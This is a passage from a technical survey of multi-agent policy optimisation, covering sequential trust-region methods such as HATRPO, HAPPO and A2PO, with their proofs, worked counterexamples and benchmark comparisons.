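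Li and colleagues aim to limit non-stationarity, which they measure for each agent by the largest KL divergence between the other agents' old and new joint policies. They prove that the average of this measure over all agents is at most the largest KL divergence of the full joint policy, so limiting the joint divergence also limits the average non-stationarity. They also bound each agent's regret, its total shortfall relative to the best policy for each successive situation. For a fixed limit, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it does not show that the agents approach optimal behaviour. It also does not imply that any single update improves the return.

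Their algorithm, MAMT, learns a separate limit for each agent:

1. It estimates how strongly two agents depend on each other from the change in one agent's value estimate when it leaves out the other's action.
2. Each agent predicts the others' actions from its own observations. The gap between predictions and actual policies, weighted by the dependence between the agents, serves as an estimate of the joint divergence.
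3. A neural network learns how this estimate depends on the individual limits.
4. The algorithm adjusts the limits to raise the predicted return while keeping the estimated divergence low.

The limits set the strength of a KL penalty for each agent, so they don't strictly bound its step.

Li and colleagues compared MAMT with a version that divides the limit equally among the agents. The two performed similarly on two simpler tasks with few agents, where the dependence between agents was strong and hardly changed. MAMT did noticeably better on two tasks with more agents, where the dependence changed during training. Even the equal split gave promising results, whereas adding PPO's clipping to an existing multi-agent method helped only slightly on one task and reduced performance on another.

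## Updating agents one after another

Agents that update simultaneously need a penalty for their effect on one another, because each update is computed without the others' new policies. If they update in turn, each agent's objective can include the new policies of the agents before it. Kuba and colleagues built an improvement guarantee on this idea, using the fact that the joint advantage and the KL divergence both split into one term per agent.

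### The advantage decomposition

Number the agents in the order in which they update. Let $Q^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m})$ be the expected return when agents 1 to $m$ take the given actions in state $s$, the other agents draw theirs from their old policies, and all agents follow their old policies afterwards. For $m=0$ this is the state value $V_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)$, and for $m=n$ it is the value of the joint action. The advantage of agent $m$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it, is

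$$A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m}) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a^{1:m-1})$$

If we add these advantages over all agents, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{m=1}^n A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s,\mathbf a) - V_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s) = A_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s, \mathbf a)$$

The multi-agent advantage decomposition holds for any cooperative Markov game and any order of the agents, because its proof only cancels terms. It doesn't require a decomposable value function, unlike methods such as VDN and QMIX, which assume that the joint value is a sum (VDN) or an increasing function (QMIX) of individual values.

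A game from *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the decomposition. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 once. Suppose both currently choose 0 with probability 0.7, which gives an expected reward of 0.75.

| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Reward | Agent 1's advantage | Agent 2's advantage, given agent 1's action | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
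| 0 and 0 | 0 | $-0.15$ | $-0.60$ | $-0.75$ |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | $-0.15$ | $+1.40$ | $+1.25$ |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | $+0.35$ | $+0.90$ | $+1.25$ |
| 1 and 1 | $-1$ | $+0.35$ | $-2.10$ | $-1.75$ |

The order of the agents changes how the joint advantage is split between them, but not its total. If agent 2 comes first, the joint advantage of 0 and 1 is $0.35 + 0.90$ instead of $-0.15 + 1.40$, and both sums equal $1.25$.

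Action 1 is better for each agent if the other keeps its old policy. If both switch to it at once, they receive $-1$, the worst possible reward. If only agent 1 switches, the expected reward rises to 1.1. For agent 2, action 0 then has an advantage of $+0.90$ and action 1 has an advantage of $-2.10$, so agent 2 chooses action 0 and the team receives a reward of 2.

The decomposition also makes it easier to search for a better joint action. Agent $m$'s advantages average to zero under its own old policy, so it always has an action whose advantage is at least zero. If every agent picks such an action in turn, the joint advantage is also at least zero. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 actions this way, instead of almost ten million joint actions, though they may miss the best joint action.

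In 2019, Dimitri Bertsekas used this kind of search for rollout, a dynamic programming method that improves a base policy by looking one decision ahead. His agents choose in turn, each assuming that the later agents will follow the base policy. Kuba and colleagues object that his analysis needs a fixed order and artificial states between the agents' choices. But the value of such a state is $Q^{1:m-1}$, so their advantage $A^m$ is the ordinary advantage in Bertsekas's expanded problem. A more important difference is that his agents choose one after another whenever they act, while Kuba and colleagues' agents take turns only during training and then act at the same time.

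### A lower bound with one term per agent

For agents that choose independently, the logarithm of the joint probability is the sum of the individual logarithms. In every state, therefore,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\boldsymbol\pi \,\|\, \tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}) = \mathbb E_{\mathbf a \sim \boldsymbol\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \frac{\pi^i(a^i \mid s)}{\tilde\pi^i(a^i \mid s)}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^n D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^i \,\|\, \tilde\pi^i)$$

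The joint policy's largest divergence over all states is at most the sum of the agents' largest divergences. It can be smaller than that sum because different agents may change most in different states.

Now apply Theorem 1 of the TRPO paper to the joint policy, split the surrogate gain with the advantage decomposition, and replace the joint divergence with the sum. The result is Kuba and colleagues' lower bound:

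$$J(\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}) \ge J(\boldsymbol\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^n \Big[L^m(\tilde\pi^{1:m-1}, \tilde\pi^m) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^m, \tilde\pi^m)\Big]$$

$$L^m(\tilde\pi^{1:m-1}, \tilde\pi^m) = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\, \mathbb E_{a^{1:m} \sim \tilde\pi^{1:m}}\big[A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)\big]$$

Here $C = 4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ as before, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any joint action. Agent $m$'s term depends on its own new policy and those of earlier agents, but not on those of later agents. Agent $m$ can always make its term zero by keeping its old policy. The divergence is then zero, and so is $L^m$, because the advantages $A^m$ average to zero under that policy whatever the earlier agents do.

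### The sequential algorithm and its guarantee

Each iteration of the exact algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the advantage of every joint action in every state under the current joint policy, and from these $\epsilon$ and $C$.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Let each agent in turn choose the policy that maximises its own term in the lower bound, given the new policies of the agents before it.

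The advantages stay the same during a round, and the agents collect no new experience between their updates. The proof of monotonic improvement is one line:

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1}) \;\ge\; J(\boldsymbol\pi_k) + \sum_{m=1}^n \max_{\pi^m}\Big[L^m(\pi_{k+1}^{1:m-1}, \pi^m) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_k^m, \pi^m)\Big] \;\ge\; J(\boldsymbol\pi_k)$$

The first inequality is the lower bound. The second holds because no maximum can be below zero, the value for an unchanged policy.

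Kuba and colleagues write that the combined improvement of many agents can be large, but the coefficient $C$ usually keeps it small. If the two agents in the table play their game repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, their return starts at 7.5, $\epsilon$ is 1.75 and $C$ is 630. Agent 1 raises its probability of choosing 1 from 0.3 to about 0.3017, agent 2 makes a slightly smaller change, and the return rises to 7.516.

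### What the proof needs

The algorithm needs the exact advantages of all joint actions, so updating the agents in turn makes it simpler to choose new policies but not to evaluate the old ones. The agents must also choose their actions independently given the state, or their KL divergences would not sum to that of the joint policy.

Each agent's update has to account for how the earlier agents have changed, and each agent must be able to keep its own policy fixed while the others change theirs. Agents that share one network cannot keep their policies fixed in this way. The agents don't have to maximise exactly, because the return cannot fall as long as every term is at least zero.

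The agents may have different action spaces and roles. The update order can change between rounds or stay the same, since the bound holds for every order. Kuba and colleagues randomise the order to prove a separate result, that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

### Policies based on local observations

The theorem assumes that the agents see the full state, but in Zhong and colleagues' experiments they often see only part of it.

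The guarantee still holds when each agent's policy depends only on its current observation, if the state determines that observation and the advantages are exact. Such policies are a special case of policies that depend on the state, so the lower bound applies to them. Each agent can still keep its term at zero by keeping its old policy, which also depends only on the current observation. An agent may have to accept a loss in one state for a gain in another that gives it the same observation, but the bound only requires the total across states to be at least zero.

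For agents with memory, we can define an extended state that contains the true state and every agent's history of observations and actions. The proof then works as before, but the advantages must also depend on the histories. In Zhong and colleagues' pseudocode, the learned value function depends only on the global state, even though some of their agents use recurrent networks, which have memory. Amato's objection to state-based values therefore applies to these agents, and the theorem does not cover them.

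### The error that remains

Of the two errors in simultaneous updates, updating in turn removes the interaction, because the agents' surrogates now add up to the surrogate of the new joint policy:

$$\sum_{m=1}^n L^m(\tilde\pi^{1:m-1}, \tilde\pi^m) = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\,\bar A(s)$$

This is why agent 2 could respond correctly to agent 1's new policy in the game with reward $a^1a^2$.

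The state shift remains when agents update in turn, because every agent still uses the old state distribution. So when one agent decides whether to go and another chooses between good and bad, the error is $1.62b^2$ whether they update together or in turn.

The benefit of updating agents in turn depends on the discount factor. The matching game has only one decision, so $C$ is zero. Agents that update in turn raise the return from 0.48 to 0.6 and then to 1, while simultaneous agents with an interaction penalty reach just under 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, most of the penalty comes from the state shift. If each of ten agents moves by a total variation distance of $\alpha$, the KL penalty is at least $79{,}200\,\epsilon\alpha^2$ per agent, and the interaction penalty for simultaneous updates would add only $1{,}800\,\epsilon\alpha^2$, or about 2%. The exact sequential algorithm can therefore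 take only slightly longer steps than an exact simultaneous one. Updating in turn matters more in practical algorithms, which take much larger steps that the lower bound does not cover.

### HATRPO and HAPPO

The practical algorithms HATRPO and HAPPO estimate each agent's surrogate from experience with the old joint policy. They don't need a separate value function for every agent, because the surrogate can be written in terms of the joint advantage:

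$$L^m = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a \sim \boldsymbol\pi}\Big[(r^m - 1)\prod_{j<m} r^j \; A_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s, \mathbf a)\Big]$$

Here $r^j$ is agent $j$'s probability ratio. Multiplying by the ratios of agents 1 to $m$ gives the expected advantage when all of them use their new policies. The $-1$ subtracts the part that agents 1 to $m-1$ have already achieved. This part doesn't depend on agent $m$'s policy, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

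Each sample therefore has a weight

$$M^m = \hat A(s,\mathbf a)\prod_{j<m} r^j$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated joint advantage. The first agent uses $\hat A$ itself. After each update, the algorithm multiplies the weight by that agent's new ratio and passes it on. An agent thus needs only one number per sample from its predecessors and never has to see their policies.

In the game from the table, suppose agent 1 raises its probability of choosing action 1 from 0.3 to 0.36. The weight for the joint action (1, 0) rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and the weight for (1, 1) falls from $-1.75$ to $-2.1$. Averaged over agent 1's actions, agent 2's benefit from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If agent 1's probability of choosing action 1 rose above 0.4, agent 2 would prefer action 0.

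HATRPO makes a TRPO update for each agent in turn, including the line search. The formula for the step is the same as in TRPO, but the gradient $g$ is now the sample average of $M^m \nabla \ln \pi^m(a^m \mid o^m)$, and the matrix $F$ comes from the agent's own average KL divergence. HAPPO instead takes ordinary gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, with $M^m$ in place of the advantage:

$$\mathbb E\big[\min\big(r^m M^m,\ \mathrm{clip}(r^m,\,1-w,\,1+w)\,M^m\big)\big]$$

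Both algorithms depart from the theorem in several ways:

| Exact algorithm | HATRPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with coefficient $C$ | Fixed KL limit $\delta$ for each agent | Clipping of each agent's own ratio |
| Largest divergence over all states | Average over sampled states | No limit on the divergence |
| Exact joint advantages | Estimates from a learned value function | Estimates from a learned value function |
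| Best policy for each agent | One approximate step with a line search | Several gradient steps |

TRPO and PPO also depart from single-agent theory in most of these ways, but the fixed limit causes another problem for teams. KL divergences add up, so ten agents with a limit of 0.01 each can change the joint policy by a divergence of 0.1. Li and He prevent this by dividing the limit by the number of agents.

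HAPPO also leaves the product of the earlier agents' ratios unclipped. If nine agents each have a ratio of 1.2 for their sampled actions, the tenth agent's weight for that sample is 5.2 times the original advantage. Such products make the estimates noisy in large teams.

### Heterogeneous-agent mirror learning

PPO's clipping limits neither the KL divergence nor the ratios, so trust-region theory cannot fully explain why it works. With this motivation, Kuba, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning*, proposed a more general theory of sequential updates, which Zhong and colleagues later extended. In this framework, each agent in turn maximises

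$$\mathbb E_{s \sim \beta}\Big[\mathbb E_{a^{1:m} \sim \tilde\pi^{1:m}}\big[A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)\big] - \mathfrak D^m(\tilde\pi^m \mid s)\Big] \quad \text{over } \tilde\pi^m \in \mathcal U(\pi^m)$$

An algorithm designer can choose three parts of this objective:

- The drift $\mathfrak D^m$ is a penalty for changing the policy. It must never be negative, and both its value and its gradient must be zero at the old policy. It may depend on the earlier agents' new policies, so the same change can cost more or less depending on what they did.
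- The neighbourhood $\mathcal U$ is the set of policies the agent may choose from. It must contain a small ball around the old policy.
- The sampling distribution $\beta$ gives every state a positive weight and changes continuously with the joint policy. It need not be the old policy's state distribution.

HATRPO has no drift, and its KL limit defines the neighbourhood. HAPPO does not restrict the neighbourhood, and its drift is the amount that clipping removes from the objective. This drift is zero until a ratio leaves the clipping interval, so it meets the conditions.

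By the theorem, every algorithm of this form improves the return monotonically and approaches the set of Nash equilibria. To prove improvement, suppose that in some state an agent's new policy had a negative expected advantage after subtracting the drift. The agent could then raise its objective by restoring its old policy in that state alone, so the new policy would not have maximized it. Every agent's expected advantage is therefore at least zero in every state. By the advantage decomposition, the joint expected advantage $\bar A(s)$ is also at least zero, so the return cannot fall, by the performance difference identity.

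This argument does not use the large coefficient $C$ and permits steps of any size. It also shows that the value of every state, not just the average return, is at least as high as before. If the advantages are exact and the policy can change freely in each state, the same reasoning gives single-agent TRPO a guarantee with a fixed KL limit, which the minorise-maximise proof does not provide.

The drift can even be zero and the neighbourhood can contain all policies. Zhong and colleagues make this choice in an algorithm called HAA2C, whose exact version is classical policy iteration carried out one agent at a time. Since the guarantee holds without any trust region, it cannot explain why trust regions help in practice.

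The condition on the neighbourhood is too weak for the proof. The proof works only if a policy in the neighbourhood stays there when the agent restores its old behaviour in one state. A KL limit ensures this, but a set that merely contains a small ball may not. In the single-agent version of the "stop" and "go" example, suppose the neighbourhood consists of a tiny ball and one distant policy that always goes and always picks "bad". The distant policy has the highest surrogate gain, 0.63, so the agent chooses it and the return falls from 0.09 to $-0.9$.

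A more serious limitation is that agents with neural networks or local observations usually can't change their behaviour in one state alone. Suppose an agent without memory can't tell apart the two states of the same example. Its first action has the effect of "go" in the first state and "bad" in the second, and its other action has the effect of "stop" in the first state and "good" in the second. If the agent picks the first action with probability $q$, the return is $0.9q(1-2q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.25$. At $q = 0.24$, the surrogate still rises with $q$, so an update with a KL limit of 0.01 moves $q$ to about 0.304. The return then falls from 0.112 to 0.107, even though the advantages and the maximisation are exact. The penalised algorithm would have avoided this loss, because its lower bound also holds for restricted policies.

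Zhong and colleagues conclude that HATRPO and HAPPO are monotonically improving instances of the framework. This is true of idealised versions, where the advantages are exact and the policy can be chosen freely in every state, but not of the neural-network versions in their experiments.

### Adding safety constraints

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended the sequential algorithm to agents with safety constraints. Each agent incurs costs that depend on the state and its own action, and the expected discounted total of each cost must stay below a threshold. The agents again take turns maximising their terms of the lower bound, but choose only among policies that also keep estimated costs below the thresholds. Under their theorem, the return never falls and every policy in the sequence satisfies the constraints.

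The argument for the return carries over from the unconstrained algorithm, provided the old policies remain allowed. The argument for the costs relies on a lemma that limits how much an agent's cost can rise:

$$J_c^i(\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}) \le J_c^i(\boldsymbol\pi) + L_c^i(\tilde\pi^i) + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^n D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h)$$

Here $J_c^i$ is agent $i$'s expected cost, $L_c^i$ is the surrogate for the effect of its own policy change, and $\nu^i$ is $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest absolute cost advantage of its own actions. Gu and colleagues stress that the surrogate does not depend on the other agents' new policies, so each agent can check its costs by itself.

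This independence makes the lemma false in general. Suppose that, in the earlier example where only agent 2 controls the light, agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 per step while the light is on. Both $L_c^1$ and $\nu^1$ are then zero, so the lemma implies that the cost cannot rise. But if agent 2 raises its probability of turning on the light from 0.5 to 0.6, agent 1's expected cost rises by 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9.

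A larger coefficient based on joint actions would not fix the lemma. If agent 2 raises its probability by $x$, the cost rises by $9x$, but the KL penalty grows only as $x^2$, so it is too small to cover the increase when $x is small. A valid bound must include the first-order effect of every agent's change on each cost. Applying the advantage decomposition to the costs would capture these effects, but each agent would then have to check its teammates' constraints as well as its own.

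## Making sequential updates work on sampled data

The sequential theorem assumes that the agents know the exact advantage of every joint action. HATRPO and HAPPO instead reuse one batch of experience and multiply each sampled advantage by the earlier agents' probability ratios:

$$R^{1:m-1} = \prod_{j=1}^{m-1} r^j$$

These weights are correct on average, but with a finite batch they add noise, which builds up along the sequence.

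### How the noise grows

Le and Ta analyse this problem in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*. If no joint advantage exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the variance of agent $m$'s weighted advantage in a state is at most

$$\epsilon^2\, \mathbb E_{\mathbf a \sim \tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}}\big[R^{1:m-1}\big]$$

The ratio averages 1 under the old policies but more than 1 under the new ones, which favour the actions with high ratios. For independent agents, the average under the new policies is a product with one factor per earlier agent, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents, at a rate that depends on how far each one moves. An agent that changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 each to 0.57 and 0.43, about the usual limit in TRPO, contributes a factor of 1.02, and sixteen such agents give 1.36. An agent that moves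 to 0.75 and 0.25 contributes 1.25, and sixteen of those give 36.

Le and Ta construct a game in which the agents move far. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 once. They receive 1 if at least half of them choose 1, and $-1$ otherwise. All start by tossing fair coins, and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1.5. The proof follows a single sampled joint action that happened to win. The first agent raises the probability of whatever it did from 0.5 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. This increases the weight that the second agent sees, so the second agent moves at least as far, and so on down the line. The expected ratio is then at least

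$$\frac{1.5^{\,m-1}}{2}$$

For the 17th agent this is about 328. (The proof treats winning and losing as equally likely, although ties make a win somewhat more likely. This changes the numbers slightly but not the exponential growth.)

Most of this growth comes from the tiny batch, because every agent in turn fits the same lucky sample and gives it more weight. In a team of 18, one agent's choice decides the outcome only 19% of the time. With unlimited data, the first agent would move only to 0.56, no later agent would move further, and the expected ratio for the 17th agent would stay below 1.3.

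The same growth appears in real training runs. Le and Ta trained HAPPO on simulated robots and scaled the advantages so that the first agent's advantages had a variance of 1. The largest variances were around 10 for a six-agent walker, around 100 for an eight-agent ant, and over one million for a 17-agent humanoid. If clipping had kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the variance for the humanoid's last agent could not have exceeded about 340, so some ratios must have gone far outside that range. HAPPO draws a new agent order every round, so at least the same agent doesn't always get the noisiest estimates.

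Agents that see their predecessors' actions before choosing their own can avoid the ratio product. The Multi-Agent Transformer does this by generating the team's actions one after another. But such agents can't act independently after training.

### Capping the ratio product

Le and Ta propose to cap the product at 1, which requires no additional parameter:

$$L^m_{\text{cap}} = \mathbb E_{s \sim \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi},\, \mathbf a \sim \boldsymbol\pi}\Big[(r^m - 1)\,\min\big(R^{1:m-1},\, 1\big)\,A_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s,\mathbf a)\Big]$$

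The variance of the weighted advantage is then at most $\epsilon^2$ for every agent, regardless of team size. Bounding the variance this way introduces a bias, because agent $m$'s update accounts for its predecessors making an action less likely but not for their making one more likely.

In the earlier game, where two agents do best by choosing different actions, raising agent 1's probability of choosing action 1 from 0.3 to 0.36 reduced agent 2's advantage for action 1 over action 0 from 0.5 to 0.2. With the cap, agent 2 calculates an advantage of 0.38, which reflects only 40% of the change. Agent 2 should prefer action 0 once agent 1's probability passes 0.4, but with the cap it does so only above 0.55, so it moves in the wrong direction between those values.

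Le and Ta prove a lower bound for the capped objective. Compared with the ordinary sequential bound, it has an additional penalty, which in terms of total variation distances is

$$\frac{4\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i<m}\alpha_i\alpha_m$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of agents. This is exactly the interaction penalty derived earlier for agents that update simultaneously. In the worst case, the cap thus gives back what updating in turn had gained. A more careful version of the proof would halve the penalty, because the cap changes only the ratios above 1.

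The penalty is quadratic, so it shrinks faster than the gain, and small enough steps still guarantee an improvement. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is also much smaller than the penalty for the state shift. However, the algorithm that Le and Ta analyse uses an average KL penalty whose weight comes from a different proof about the rate of convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Neither that algorithm nor the practical versions, clip-HAPPO and clip-HATRPO, maximise the lower bound.

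In the experiments, clip-HAPPO kept the variance near 1. It had the best overall results across nine robot tasks, with the clearest gains on the walkers and on swimmers with many agents. On the humanoid, where the variance problem was worst, it did only about as well as HAPPO. Clip-HATRPO beat HATRPO on all nine tasks. Clip-HAPPO also came first on two of three hard StarCraft maps. On the third, with 27 marines, HAPPO became unstable and MAPPO did slightly better than clip-HAPPO. In three simple particle worlds with at most three agents, the differences were negligible, and HATRPO and clip-HATRPO did best in one.

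Collecting less data per update tests the explanation more directly, because it should hurt the noisier method more. With half the usual number of parallel simulations, clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO on five of six robot tasks, and with a quarter, on four. With only one or two simulations, both methods failed. Le and Ta also observed that high variance was not always harmful, and they suggest it sometimes helps exploration.

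### When one agent undoes another's improvement

Ratio products correct for what the other agents do at the same time step, but not for what the team will do later in the episode. *Order Matters*, which introduced agent-by-agent policy optimisation (A2PO), argues that individual agents therefore lose their guarantee of improvement.

Suppose agent 2 moves first and can either stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or go. If it goes, agent 1 then wins 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 otherwise. Agent 2 goes half the time and the discount factor is 0.9, so the return is $-0.09$. Agent 1 updates first and raises its chance of winning to 0.6. The return rises to 0.09, and going is now worth 0.18. But in the batch, going still has its old value of $-0.18$, so agent 2 updates to go less often. If it goes with probability 0.4, the return falls from 0.09 to 0.072.

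The round as a whole still improved the return, as the sequential theorem guarantees, but agent 2's update undid part of agent 1's improvement. One remedy is to collect a new batch after every agent's update, which makes each update an ordinary single-agent problem. But with $n$ agents, each then learns from only $1/n$ of the data.

The formal version of the charge in *Order Matters* is a bound on the error of a simple surrogate for agent $i$. The bound contains the term

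$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j<i}\alpha_j$$

which agent $i$ cannot reduce by taking a smaller step. This overstates the problem. The surrogate adds the whole advantage of the new joint policy to the return that the team has already reached, so it counts the earlier agents' gains twice. If agent $i$ keeps its old policy, the true return does not change at all. The example shows the real difficulty, which is that agent $i$ may move in the wrong direction because its advantages are out of date.

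### The A2PO correction

A2PO reuses the batch but re-estimates the advantages before each agent's update. Let $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ be the amount by which one step turned out better than the value function predicted, and let $R_t$ be the joint ratio of the current, partly updated team at step $t$. The corrected advantage is

$$\hat A(s_t,\mathbf a_t) = \delta_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k} \lambda \min(1, R_{t+j})\Big)\,\delta_{t+k}$$

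Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the tradeoff between bias and noise. If the updated agents have become less likely to take the actions that followed, the later outcomes count for less.

In the example, with $\lambda = 1$ and a value function that is exact for the old policies, the correction raises the estimated value of agent 2's "go" action from $-0.18$ to $-0.036$. The true value is 0.18, but agent 2 still prefers to stop because the estimate is negative. The estimate is too low because each ratio is capped at 1, which reduces the weight of agent 1's losses without increasing the weight of its wins. If agent 1 had raised its chance of winning to 0.8, the estimate would be 0.108, and agent 2 would correctly go more often.

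The theorem for A2PO limits the error of agent $i$'s surrogate to

$$\frac{4\gamma\epsilon^i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha_i\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_j + \frac{\xi^i}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon^i$ is the largest advantage under the partly updated policy and $\xi^i$ is the largest error of the corrected advantage. The first term is quadratic if all agents shorten their steps together. With ten equal steps, the sum over agents is 55 times the squared step, whereas the comparable bound for HAPPO has 100.

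The second term weakens the guarantee because it does not depend on agent $i$'s step, and in the example it shrinks only in proportion to agent 1's step, as the gain does. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only if the correction is accurate enough. *Order Matters* argues that $\xi^i$ falls as the value function learns, but in the example $\xi^i$ does not fall, because the value function keeps fitting returns from the old policies.

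The practical algorithm also clips the joint ratio twice, as CoPPO does, and gives agents that update early a narrower clip range. An early agent's change affects everyone who follows, so a large first step would leave the later agents little room. The width for the $k$th of $n$ agents is

$$w_k = w\Big(c + (1-c)\frac{k}{n}\Big)$$

With $w = 0.2$, $c = 0.5$ and ten agents, it grows from 0.11 for the first agent to 0.2 for the last.

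Adding the correction to HAPPO improved its results significantly, though A2PO still performed better. A similar correction did not generally improve MAPPO and CoPPO, which update all agents at once. A2PO also matched or exceeded the final performance of the method that collects a new batch for every agent.

### Which agent should go first

The sequential lower bound holds for any order in which the agents update, but the size of the improvement can depend on that order. Kuba and colleagues found that HATRPO learned better with a new random order each round than with a fixed one. But Le and Ta saw little difference when they repeated the comparison with HAPPO and clip-HAPPO on a six-agent walker and a 17-agent humanoid.

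A2PO chooses which agent to update next with a semi-greedy rule, alternating between a random agent and the agent whose actions currently have the largest average absolute advantage. The idea comes from optimisation methods that change one block of variables at a time, starting where the slope is steepest. In *Order Matters*'s tests, this rule beat fixed, random and fully greedy orders on every task.

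These findings may not contradict one another, since the three groups tested different algorithms. One reason order might matter is that a fixed order always leaves the same agent with the noisiest estimates. Capping the ratio product mostly removes this problem, but it does not explain why plain HAPPO was also insensitive to the order. Two tasks are too few to settle the question.

### Dividing a KL budget unequally

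HATRPO gives every agent the same KL limit, even if one agent has much to gain and another almost nothing. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026) instead limits the sum of the agents' divergences and lets the agents compete for shares of that total.

Their first method, HATRPO-G, is greedy. It computes a trial update for every remaining agent using all of the remaining KL budget, and scores each update by its predicted gain per unit of KL divergence. The agent with the highest score updates, the algorithm subtracts that update's KL divergence from the budget, and the process repeats. If one agent uses all of the remaining budget, none is left for the agents that have not yet updated.

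The second method, HATRPO-W, borrows a formula that engineers use to divide transmission power among noisy channels. An agent with expected gain $U_i$ receives

$$\delta_i = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{U_i}{\lambda} - 1\Big)$$

and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ until the shares add up to the budget. For small budgets this comes close to winner-takes-all. If the total is 0.03, an agent gets a share only if its expected gain is within 3% of the highest. (The paper defines $U_i$ as the expected advantage under the agent's prior policy, which would be zero for everyone if the advantages were exact. The formula needs the expected advantage of a new policy.)

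The derivation assumes that the gain is proportional to the KL divergence, but for small steps it grows with the square root. Suppose three agents have gains of $3\sqrt{\delta_1}$, $2\sqrt{\delta_2}$ and $\sqrt{\delta_3}$, and share a budget of 0.03:

| Division of the budget | Shares | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Best | 0.019, 0.009, 0.002 | 0.65 |
| Winner takes all | 0.030, 0, 0 | 0.52 |

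The best division gives each agent a share proportional to the square of its slope. It beats equal shares by 8%, while giving everything to the strongest agent is worse than equal shares.

Shek and colleagues state a lower bound for the greedy method, in which the predicted gain is at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible. The penalty is the usual sum of KL divergences, so it normally shrinks faster than the gain. But the 63% comes from a theorem about submodular functions, where each agent contributes less than it would have if added earlier. They assert this property without proving it, and the property fails in the game with reward $a^1a^2$. There, agent 2 can gain 0.25 if it updates alone and 0.75 if agent 1 updates first.

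In experiments with equal total budgets, HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W improved on HATRPO's final performance by 25.2% and 22.5%, respectively. HATRPO-G's standard deviation was 39% larger than HATRPO-W's. The tests included nine Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks and a game in which four agents earn the top reward only if all choose 1. HATRPO took longest to reach 99% of that reward, especially with small budgets. Training times were similar for 10 to 100 agents.

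In another test, two agents started near a low peak of the reward, with a higher peak further away. HATRPO stayed at the low peak, while both new methods gave one agent enough of the budget to leave it. Concentrating the budget lets one agent take a much longer step than equal shares allow, which may explain more of the improvement than the formulas do.

### What the benchmarks show

In 2021, Kuba and colleagues ran the first experiments with HATRPO and HAPPO, comparing them with MAPPO on StarCraft maps. All three methods won essentially every battle, so the results did not show which was better. On Multi-Agent MuJoCo, both sequential methods beat MAPPO and IPPO, and their lead grew with the number of agents. Zhong and colleagues later extended the tests to six benchmarks, including football and pairs of simulated robot hands. They reported better and more stable results than MAPPO for teams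 whose members have different roles.

Later comparisons are less favourable to the original algorithms. The following median win rates come from *Order Matters*, where the agents shared one network in all StarCraft tests:

| StarCraft maps | MAPPO | CoPPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine maps | 88.7% | 90.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84.4% | 84.4% | 96.9% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
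| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 93.8% |

HAPPO lost its lead on the two hardest maps with mixed units. The agents shared one network there, which removes HAPPO's guarantee, so this did not test the algorithm as Kuba and colleagues designed it. However, A2PO did well with a shared network. In five-a-side football, where each agent had its own network, A2PO scored 9.0 goals on average, compared with 4.4 for CoPPO, 2.7 for HAPPO and 2.0 for MAPPO. A2PO completed 67% of its passes, compared with 49% for HAPPO and 19% for MAPPO.

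Le and Ta ran the most recent comparison with separate networks and took the settings for the older methods from published, tuned configurations. MAPPO compared more favorably than in the 2021 results. Clip-HATRPO beat HATRPO on every robot task, and Le and Ta describe it as comparable to MAPPO, which suggests that plain HATRPO often trailed MAPPO. On StarCraft, MAPPO won on the map with 27 identical marines and fell behind on one with mixed units.

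Each group was also testing its own method, so none of these comparisons is neutral. Together, they support using sequential updates for teams whose agents have different roles and separate networks, but they do not show that HATRPO or HAPPO is generally better than MAPPO.

### Teams of language models

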